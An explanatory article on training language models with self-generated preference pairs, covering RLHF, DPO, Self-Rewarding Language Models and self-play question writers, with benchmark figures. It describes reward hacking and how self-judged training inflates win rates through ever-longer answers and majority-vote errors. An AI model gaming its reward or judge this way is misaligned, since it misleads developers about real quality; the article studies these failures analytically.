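# Training language models on preference pairs they generate themselves, round after round

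## What does this kind of training replace, and with what?

Training on self-generated preference pairs is a way to improve a language model that can already write. The model answers a question several times and marks one of its answers as better than another. A training step then makes the better kind of answer more likely. In the fullest version, the model also writes the questions. The improved model then repeats the cycle, and each cycle is called a round. Paid workers used to make most of these judgements, so the method is easiest to understand as the older, human-run procedure with some parts replaced.

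### Learning from people's comparisons

After pretraining, a language model can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions in the same style, because web pages contain both. To address this, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a three-step method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

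OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 requests, such as "write a story about a wise frog". Some of the requests came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and others from the contractors. Fine-tuning then adjusted the model's parameters to make each written answer more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

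Good answers are slow to write, and a set of them contains no examples of what to avoid. People often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). So in the next step the InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 questions. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each preference pair consists of a question and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Even human labels are noisy; any two of the contractors who supplied the training data agreed about 73% of the time.

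A reward model turns these comparisons into a score. It is a separate model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number. Nobody has told it what the right number is, only which of two answers should get the higher one, and the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952 bridges the gap:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

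Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all the pairs. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question changes nothing.

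The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices break this rule, especially when a dataset pools choices from different groups. It also notes that fitted Bradley–Terry models get only about 70% of comparisons right. Some of those errors probably come from the labels rather than the formula, since the InstructGPT reward models predicted their own labellers' choices 72% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

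The last step is reinforcement learning from the score. The policy (the language model being trained) answers a new question, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. The score then rises without the quality rising, which is called reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 questions without human labels, and their contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

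Proximal policy optimization (PPO) needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that doesn't need this network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), scores them, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two count as +1 and the others as −1. Training then makes the first two more likely and the others less likely.

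### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that the older procedure pursues,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is a high average score minus a penalty for drift. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, KL measures how far the policy's spread of answers has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

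$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the question, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same question, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

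$D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. The subscripts $w$ (winner) and $l$ (loser) mark the chosen and rejected answers. The gain $g(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen answer's gain and the rejected answer's.

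Take one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the usual setting in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both gains and the margin are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss drops to about 0.474.

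The margin and loss would be the same if the chosen answer fell by 1 and the rejected answer fell by 6. DPO rewards the gap between the two answers and doesn't require the chosen answer's probability to rise.

A pair's push on the policy shrinks as its margin grows. The push is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.378 at the end, so pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order count most. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, their summarisation model repeated the word "when" over and over. But if a pair is mislabelled and the policy has already come to favour the truly better answer, the weighting pushes the policy especially hard in the wrong direction.

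### Where the answers and the verdicts come from

The DPO loss takes a question, two answers and a label for which answer is better. It has no term for where the answers or the label came from, so developers can change either source without changing the formula.

Offline training uses a fixed dataset collected earlier, often with answers from other models, while online training uses answers from the current policy. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) separates this distinction from the choice of algorithm. DPO can work online as soon as something can compare fresh answers during training, although people often describe it as an offline method and reinforcement learning as an online one. Training in rounds falls between the two, because the pairs are fresh when a round begins but become outdated as the policy changes. Human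 labellers can also supply the comparisons for each round, though more slowly. Llama 2 and the early Claude models learned from human comparisons collected in weekly batches, according to *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024).

A language model can judge which answer is better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf model a question and two answers and read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers ran every pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this statistically as substituting a model's probability of preferring one answer for the human probability. The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities match and how the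 mismatch affects the trained policy.

Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on model labels to those of the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. But the judge was much larger than the policy, an advantage a model lacks when it judges itself. In a smaller experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the initial policy were the same model. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. A score that a model gives its own answer and is then trained on is called a self-reward.

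Much of the evidence on self-generated pairs comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 fixed questions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer them, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges which answer is better. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

This judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or detailed and compared the results with its normal answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question, and then set the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% on the same test. Its rankings of models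 were also closer to those of human voters on the Chatbot Arena website (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

Researchers still use the test. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 28.3% to 47.5%. Such scores are useful for comparing small models with one another, but they are of little use for assessing frontier models because the baseline dates from 2023. Another concern arises when a language model's preferences drive the training, because the test's judge is also a language model and the two may share tastes that people do not.

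### Who does which job

The procedure has four jobs: writing questions, answering them, comparing the answers, and training on the result. The table shows who or what typically does each job under the three kinds of feedback.

| Job | Human feedback | Feedback from another model | Self-generated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Users and paid contractors | Usually people, through existing datasets | The policy |
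| Answering | The policy, after learning from human-written answers | The policy, or models that supplied an existing dataset | The policy |
| Comparing | Paid contractors | A separate model, often a larger one | The policy, acting as judge |
| Training | DPO or reinforcement learning, set up by developers | The same | The same |

The bottom row is the same in every column, since developers still choose the algorithm, the value of $\beta$ and the number of rounds. In the middle column, the main change is that a model compares the responses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which mixed human and model preferences, was an early case. In the right-hand column, the model also writes the questions, so it chooses what it practises on.

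Few systems match the right-hand column in every row, and their names are a poor guide to which rows they do match. In the main experiments of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes and judges the answers, but a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new questions. The term "self-play" is used even more loosely. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), the policy learns to tell human-written answers from those of its own previous version. People have in effect settled every comparison in advance, and the paper acknowledges that the human data limits the result. In S-SPPO, another "self-play" method, the policy writes the answers, but the roughly 60,000 questions come from the existing UltraFeedback dataset, and a separate small model, PairRM, compares the answers. Chen and colleagues say that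 they used no additional human-annotated preferences during training, but a preference model like PairRM has to learn from somebody's earlier comparisons.

These methods still fit the field's own definition of self-improvement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation, and they explicitly allow outside teachers, verifiers and reward models inside it. Recent systems that do write their own questions often get help with the checking. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) lists several. Absolute Zero runs code to validate its tasks and solutions, while VHG uses a stronger outside model, GPT-5.4, to verify its mathematics problems. The paper's own method relies less on outside help. It trains the policy beforehand to reject invalid questions and has a frozen copy of the same base model check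 whether a new question repeats another.

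## How does one round of training work?

A round begins with a model that can both answer questions and judge answers. This model makes preference pairs, and training on them produces a new model. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University described the full procedure in January 2024. Later systems adapt it by changing how they obtain questions, score answers or form pairs.

The recipe is old for this field, but researchers still use it. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose it as one of two representative methods to test, and they describe the results of such training as mixed across settings. The experiments in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) follow the same basic procedure. In each of two rounds, the policy samples four answers to each question, judges them itself and is trained on the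 resulting pairs with DPO.

Yuan and colleagues use M0 for the pretrained Llama 2 70B and M1 for that model after supervised fine-tuning on the seed data. The first round produces M2, and the second produces M3. They call the supervised stage "Iteration 1", so their three iterations include only two rounds of training on self-generated pairs.

### Preparing the model to answer and to judge

Llama 2 70B is a pretrained model, so it needs examples of both jobs before the first round. The examples come from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote answers to questions and ranked them.

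To train the model to answer questions, Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 English questions with their answers. They took only the first exchange of each conversation and only the answers that people had ranked highest. The model fine-tuned on this set alone is the supervised baseline in later comparisons.

Examples of judging were harder to get. Each one needs a question and an answer as input, and a short justification followed by a score out of 5 as the target output. Open Assistant has rankings but no scores or justifications, so the researchers had the supervised baseline write them. They kept its output only where the scores put the answers in the same order as people had. If people ranked three answers A, B, C from best to worst, scores of 4, 3 and 1 would pass this filter, but scores of 3, 4 and 1 would fail it. Since a large share of the scores were 4, the researchers also removed some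 examples with that score to make the set more balanced.

This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing. In one example, someone answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be "an enthusiastic human" pretending to be an assistant. The reply scored 1 out of 5, with one point for relevance and none for the other four criteria. A model wrote the justification and the score, and a human ranking was used to decide whether to include them in the training set.

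M1 learns from both sets at once. The judging examples make it a usable judge. Without them, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models were far worse than M2 and M3. The judging examples do not seem to make M1 a worse writer, since it won 30.5% of direct comparisons with the supervised baseline, lost 30.9%, and tied the rest.

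### From a new question to four scored answers

Each round needs questions that the policy has not trained on. A model writes them through few-shot prompting, in which it is given a few examples and produces another of the same kind. Yuan and colleagues gave the model eight questions at a time, six from the human-written seed data and two that the model had generated earlier. They then filtered out new questions that overlapped too much with existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length.

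In the main runs, the fixed Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's assistant version of the same base model, wrote a pool of questions in advance, and each round used a fresh part of the pool. According to the published version, a fixed writer made the filtering simpler. An appendix tests the trained models M1, M2 and M3 as question writers on 30 prompts, and all three produced new questions every time. M2 and M3 tended to write a few questions and then start answering them, so their output would need some trimming. The researchers checked these questions by hand but did not train on them, so the test doesn't show whether they would work as well as the pool. Later systems have used self-written questions much more extensively.

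To follow the rest of the round, take an invented question: "Why do onions make people cry, and how can I avoid it?"

The policy answers the prompt four times. It picks each token at random, using a temperature of 0.7 to favour likelier tokens somewhat more than its raw probabilities would. It excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up about 10% of the probability. Always picking the likeliest token would produce the same answer four times, leaving nothing to compare.

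Next the same model judges each answer separately. The judging prompt contains the question, the answer and a scale on which points add up:

1. The answer gets a point if it is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete.
2. It gets another if it covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It gets a third if it deals with the basic elements of the question in a useful way, even if it reads like a blog post or a search result.
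4. It gets a fourth if it is clearly written as an AI assistant's reply, addresses the question directly and fully, and is well organised.
5. It gets a fifth if it fits the user's question perfectly, contains nothing superfluous and shows expert knowledge.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. Because the model generates text from left to right, the justification can influence the score. The prompt also mentions using knowledge from web search, although the model could not search. That wording was left over from an earlier prompt.

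The wording of this prompt makes a large difference. An earlier version described five grades and had the model choose one. With that prompt, the supervised baseline ranked two answers in the same order as people did only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% with the additive prompt. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.18 with human judgements, so the answers people preferred tended to score slightly lower. Yuan and colleagues think the additive prompt works better because it breaks one difficult choice into several easier ones.

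The model samples its judgements too, so the same answer can get a 2 on one attempt and a 3 on the next. It therefore judges every answer three times, and the average becomes the self-reward. The four onion answers might come out like this:

| Answer | What it contains | Three scores | Average | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explains that cutting an onion releases an irritating gas, and recommends chilling it and using a sharp knife | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Chosen |
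| B | Explains the gas but gives no advice | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | Discarded |
| C | Gives the advice but no explanation | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Discarded |
| D | Tells a story about a grandmother's kitchen and says that onions are strong | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | Rejected |

If the model had judged each answer only once, it could easily have ranked B above C. The order of these middle two doesn't matter here, because neither goes into the pair.

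### From the scores to a new model

The answer with the highest average score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. This rule came from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced training with DPO in repeated rounds a month before Yuan and colleagues' paper. Xu, Lee and colleagues also sampled four answers, but scored them with a separate reward model that stayed the same throughout. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following test, a second round of training raised their DPO model's win rate from 50.2% to 53.6%. Yuan and colleagues instead had the policy score its own answers, so the scoring changes whenever the policy does.

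If all four answers have the same average score, the question yields no pair. That could easily happen with a question like "What is the capital of France?", where four short correct answers might all get a 4.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 questions, and the second produced 6,942 from about 15,000. The share of questions that led to a pair therefore fell from roughly 79% to 46%. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the drop, but tied scores are a likely cause. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up also from Meta, reports that the five-point scale often gives ties and that scores increasingly cluster near the maximum as training goes on. With four answers per question and three judgements per answer, the second round involved around 60,000 answers and 180,000 judgements, all generated by the model.

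Many real pairs are less clear-cut than the onion example. Yuan and colleagues show one for a question about taking better photos with a smartphone. Both answers list the same eight tips, with two in swapped positions. The winning answer also names some editing apps and ends with a sentence about practice. It is hard to say that either answer is much better, but training still treats one as right and the other as wrong.

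DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and normally the policy from the start of the round as the reference model. For the onion question, training widens the gap between answers A and D.

DPO uses only the fact that A beat D, not their scores, so it treats a pair with averages of 4.67 and 1.33 the same as one with 4.67 and 4.33. With three judgements per answer, the narrower gap amounts to one point on one judgement, which could be chance. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest makes narrow gaps less common but doesn't eliminate them.

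The rejected answers are important. Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on 11,254 self-generated answers that had scored a perfect 5, without any rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%, and they found no configuration in which this approach helped.

Training used batches of 16 pairs, so one pass through the data took about 250 updates in the first round and 430 in the second. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 updates and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare each copy's answers to 253 validation questions with those of the previous copy. They used the results to decide when to stop. Although the model labeled the preference pairs itself, an outside model helped choose which copy to keep from each round.

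That version becomes M2. In the second round, M2 answers a new batch of questions and judges its own answers, and training continues from M2 rather than M1. Xu and colleagues had instead restarted from the supervised model each time and mixed the original human preferences back in.

### What two rounds changed

Yuan and colleagues compared the models head to head by having GPT-4 judge their answers to 256 test questions. They gave GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if its judgment changed with the order. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the questions and lost on 11.7%. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. M3 also beat the supervised baseline on 62.5% and lost on 9.8%.

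On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. M3 ranked above Claude 2 (17.19%) and an early GPT-4 (15.76%) on the leaderboard at the time. It also ranked above Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.87%), which started from the same base model and was trained with far more human preference data. These figures are impressive for a model trained on fewer than 5,000 seed examples, but they measure how favorably GPT-4 judged the answers, and few people would have considered M3 more capable than GPT-4.

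The researchers checked whether people agreed. For 50 of the test questions, they compared each model's answer with the baseline's without knowing which model had written which. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. The later models again did better, but the test was small and the judges were the paper's own authors.

A more surprising claim is that the model also became a better judge. The researchers measured this with the held-out Open Assistant examples, where people had ranked an average of 2.85 answers per question:

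| Agreement with human rankings | Supervised baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers put in the same order as people put them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Questions with the whole ranking right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
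| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

In the top row, the judging examples, which were filtered using people's rankings, added 13.6 percentage points before the first round, and the two rounds together added 3.0. The rank correlations, by contrast, rose more during the rounds. Judging improved during the rounds even though the self-generated pairs contain no examples of it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a matter of following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at judging.

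Good agreement with people on this test doesn't guarantee good labels for training. The test uses answers that people wrote, which can differ a lot in quality. During a round, the model compares four of its own answers, which may be as similar as the two lists of photo tips. Even on the test, M3 disagrees with people on nearly one pair in five, and it ranks all the answers to a question correctly only about one time in seven.

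### Where the gains stop

When the researchers divided the AlpacaEval questions into categories, they found that the model had improved in most of them but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. They interpret this to mean that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

Results were similar on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. From M1 to M3, the average for writing, role-play, the humanities and similar subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10, while the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the Open Assistant questions, few of which involve reasoning. The judging prompt may also have contributed. None of its five points explicitly depends on whether the answer is correct, so a clear, well-organised solution with a mistake could still score highly.

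Scores fell slightly on some standard benchmarks with fixed answers. Between M1 and M3, accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder science questions of ARC, from 60.3% to 57.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. It stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers describe this as roughly maintaining the model's abilities and note that the training questions had little to do with these tasks. That description seems fair, but the results also mean that M3's higher win rates did not come from greater knowledge.

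The main results cover only one base model and two rounds. The conference version adds a third round, after which the AlpacaEval win rate reached 22.97%. The win rate rose by 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 percentage points in the three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to stop eventually. They ran no safety evaluation, and the scoring scale doesn't specifically penalise harmful answers.

Answer length is the biggest problem for interpreting the results. On AlpacaEval, M1's answers averaged 1,092 characters, M2's 1,552 and M3's 2,552. GPT-4 tends to choose longer answers, and the length-controlled version of the test did not exist yet when the paper came out. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the improvement, but we can't tell from their figures how much.

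*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later reran the standard recipe for three rounds on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The ordinary win rate rose steadily from 16.14% to 28.44%, much as it had in the original work. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% after one round, then fell to 24.82% and 24.01%, while the answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Nearly all of the apparent progress came from longer answers, and the small real gain from the first round had mostly disappeared by the third.

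The pairing rule helps explain why answers grow longer from round to round. If the judge tends to score long answers higher, the highest-scoring answer will often be longer than the lowest-scoring one, and DPO will train the policy to write longer answers. In the next round all four answers are longer, and the judge again tends to pick the longest. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a simple correction. The shortest of the answers that score close to the top becomes the chosen one, and the longest of those close to the bottom becomes the rejected one.

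The recipe did much better with this correction. The follow-up used it as a comparison method on Llama 3 8B, with seven answers per question and eleven judgements per answer. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% to 35.49%, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. The correction may not explain all of the difference from the Mistral run, because this run also started from a stronger model and used many more judgements per answer. But it shows that a model can improve by training on its own judgements without simply learning to write longer answers.

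## How does the model write its own questions?

In Yuan and colleagues' main runs, a fixed model wrote all the questions before training began, so the questions couldn't adapt to what the policy learned. This limits training because DPO and GRPO can learn from a question only if the policy's answers to it get different scores. As the policy improves, it answers more of the fixed set equally well every time, and those questions stop contributing. Questions so hard that every answer fails don't contribute either. A system that writes new questions can replace both kinds, although the simplest method doesn't try to distinguish the questions that are too easy from those that are too hard.

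### Imitating a few examples

That method gives a model some questions as examples and has it write more. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They used the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained eight tasks from the pool, with the same mix of human-written and generated tasks that Yuan and colleagues later used. New tasks joined the pool if they passed several filters.

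The main filter compares wording using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and relates it to the length of the texts. Wang and colleagues kept a new task only if it scored below 0.7 against every task in the pool. If the pool contains "Write a poem about a cat", then "Write a poem about a dog" shares five of its six words, scores 0.83 and is rejected. "Compose some verses on my cat" is nearly the same task as the one in the pool, but it scores only 0.17 and passes. The filter therefore removes near-copies but can let through tasks that are new only in wording. Another filter removed tasks containing words such as "image" or "graph", which a text-only model usually can't handle.

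Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 tasks. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with an acceptable answer. A system that trains on comparisons can use a bad answer as the rejected one. Self-Instruct used supervised fine-tuning instead, which trained the model to imitate good and bad answers alike. Even so, GPT-3's score on a set of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Much of that gain probably came from learning to respond to a request at all, since the original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text.

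*SeRL* (2025) still uses the 0.7 threshold and the keyword list, and it also drops questions on which the model's answers agree too much or too little. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) uses training logs to replace some of the seed examples during training. In both methods, the current state of the policy affects which questions it is trained on.

### Rewriting the most useful questions

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) builds a method called eva around that influence. Eva starts from an existing set of questions. The policy answers each one several times, and an outside reward model scores the answers. Eva measures a question's usefulness as the best answer's score minus the worst answer's.

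Suppose the answers to one question score between 0.2 and 0.9, those to a second between 0.85 and 0.9, and those to a third between 0.1 and 0.2. The three questions then have a usefulness of 0.7, 0.05 and 0.1. Since eva draws questions in proportion to their usefulness, it picks the first 82% of the time, the second, which is too easy, 6%, and the third, which is too hard, 12%.

A language model then rewrites the selected questions. Some of its instructions make a question more demanding, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step, and others move it to a new topic or have a different kind of person ask it. The policy answers the new questions, and the best and worst answers to each form a preference pair for DPO. Eva therefore trains on preference pairs, but it gets the scores from outside the policy and never trains the question writer.

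In theory, the score gap stands in for regret, the difference between the reward the policy gets and the reward the best possible policy would get. The best possible policy isn't available, so the best sampled answer takes its place. As a result, if the policy can't produce a good answer at all, the gap is small even when there is a lot to learn.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma 2 9B with 10,000 questions, measuring win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from real users. A first round of ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%, and a second round on rewritten questions raised it to 60.1%. A second round on 10,000 new questions instead, mostly written by people, raised it to 59.8%. The rewritten questions therefore worked about as well as new ones, which matters most when no new ones are available. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the second round made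 almost no difference with either kind of question, moving the win rate from 55.0% to between 55.4% and 55.7%.

They also compared ways of choosing which questions to rewrite:

| Questions that eva favours | Arena-Hard win rate after the second round |
|---|---|
| Largest gap between best and worst answer | 60.1% |
| Highest average score | 58.5% |
| No preference | 57.5% |
| Lowest average score | 56.7% |
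| Largest variance in scores | 54.8% |
| Smallest gap between best and worst answer | 52.3% |

With 500 test questions, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is probably real. The poor result for variance is odd, because variance and the gap both measure how much the scores differ. Rewriting the selected questions also mattered, since training on them unchanged gave only 55.3%.

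### Training a question writer against the answerer

A more active approach also trains the question writer. The writer's reward depends on how well the answerer does, and reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce the kinds of question that earn high rewards. Of the three systems below, two rely mainly on majority votes and the third uses numerical scores, and none of them trains on preference pairs.

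*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives a model only a short description of a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The model writes a problem, answers it four times and treats the most common answer as correct. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. For writing the problem, the model gets a reward of 1 if some of the answers agree but not all, as with 12, 12, 12 and 15. It gets 0 if all four agree, because the problem looks too easy, or if all four differ, because the problem looks too hard. For programming problems, the model also writes five tests, and it gets the problem-writing reward if its program passes some of them but not all.

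Chen and colleagues did not penalize repetition. Their model wrote problems one at a time, and they updated the question writer every five steps, which kept the problems varied. When they instead had the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with instructions to vary the difficulty, the problems were more alike and the model learned less.

With this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A coding version of the model rose from 32.0% to 39.1% on competition problems. Part of the improvement has little to do with better reasoning, because a control run that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Formatting could therefore explain over two-thirds of the gain in algebra. With a question writer that stayed fixed, the scores on the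 three tests were 93.4%, 56.3% and 34.3%, so training it added little in arithmetic and somewhat more in algebra and coding. The researchers report the best test score each run reached in 100 steps, which inflates the trained models' results.

One of their examples shows the weakness of voting. After 20 steps, the question writer produced 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The answerer truncated 3.69 to 3 and got 235, although the correct answer is about 235.7. Training rewards a mistake like this if most of the sampled answers contain it.

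Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two separate copies of a base model and train them in turn. The answerer tries each mathematics problem ten times. If $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question writer earns

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition, and never less than 0. Before the penalty, a problem with five matching answers earns 1, one with seven earns 0.6, and one with ten earns nothing.

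The preference for an even split has a statistical basis. If the answerer is right with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at one half, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0 at 1. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the answerer's distance from the best possible policy is at least proportional to this variance, so an even split guarantees the most room to learn. But this argument is about correctness, while R-Zero measures agreement, so an ambiguous problem can split the vote as evenly as a difficult one.

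To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the problems in a batch by similar wording, using the BLEU measure. Each problem then loses points equal to its group's share of the batch, so if 32 of 128 problems are near-copies, each of them loses 0.25. After a few training steps, the question writer produces 8,000 problems, and the answerer trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers match its most common answer. The average score on seven mathematics tests was 49.1 with both the repetition penalty and this filter, 47.4 without the filter and 45.8 without the penalty.

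Those figures are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which started at 42.6. Problems from an untrained question writer raised it to 45.0, so training the question writer produced more than half of the gain. That training mattered less for the 8-billion-parameter version, which rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with the untrained question writer and to 53.7 with the trained one. In the same comparison, *Absolute Zero* (2025), which trains models on coding tasks they write themselves, scored 46.4 and 52.7 respectively.

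R-Zero's problems became harder from round to round, as intended, but its labels, which were the model's majority answers, became less accurate. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. In the fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell to 46.5. Wrong labels only partly explain this drop. Judged against Gemini's answers, a much smaller model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, whereas the larger one kept improving at 49%. When one model both wrote and solved the problems, the labels were less accurate and performance declined after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

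*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to open-ended requests, where a majority vote makes no sense. One Llama 3.2 3B model writes questions when it receives a special prompt and otherwise answers them. A reward model scores the answers. The reward for writing a question is the negative of the average score, so the questions that get the worst answers receive the highest reward.

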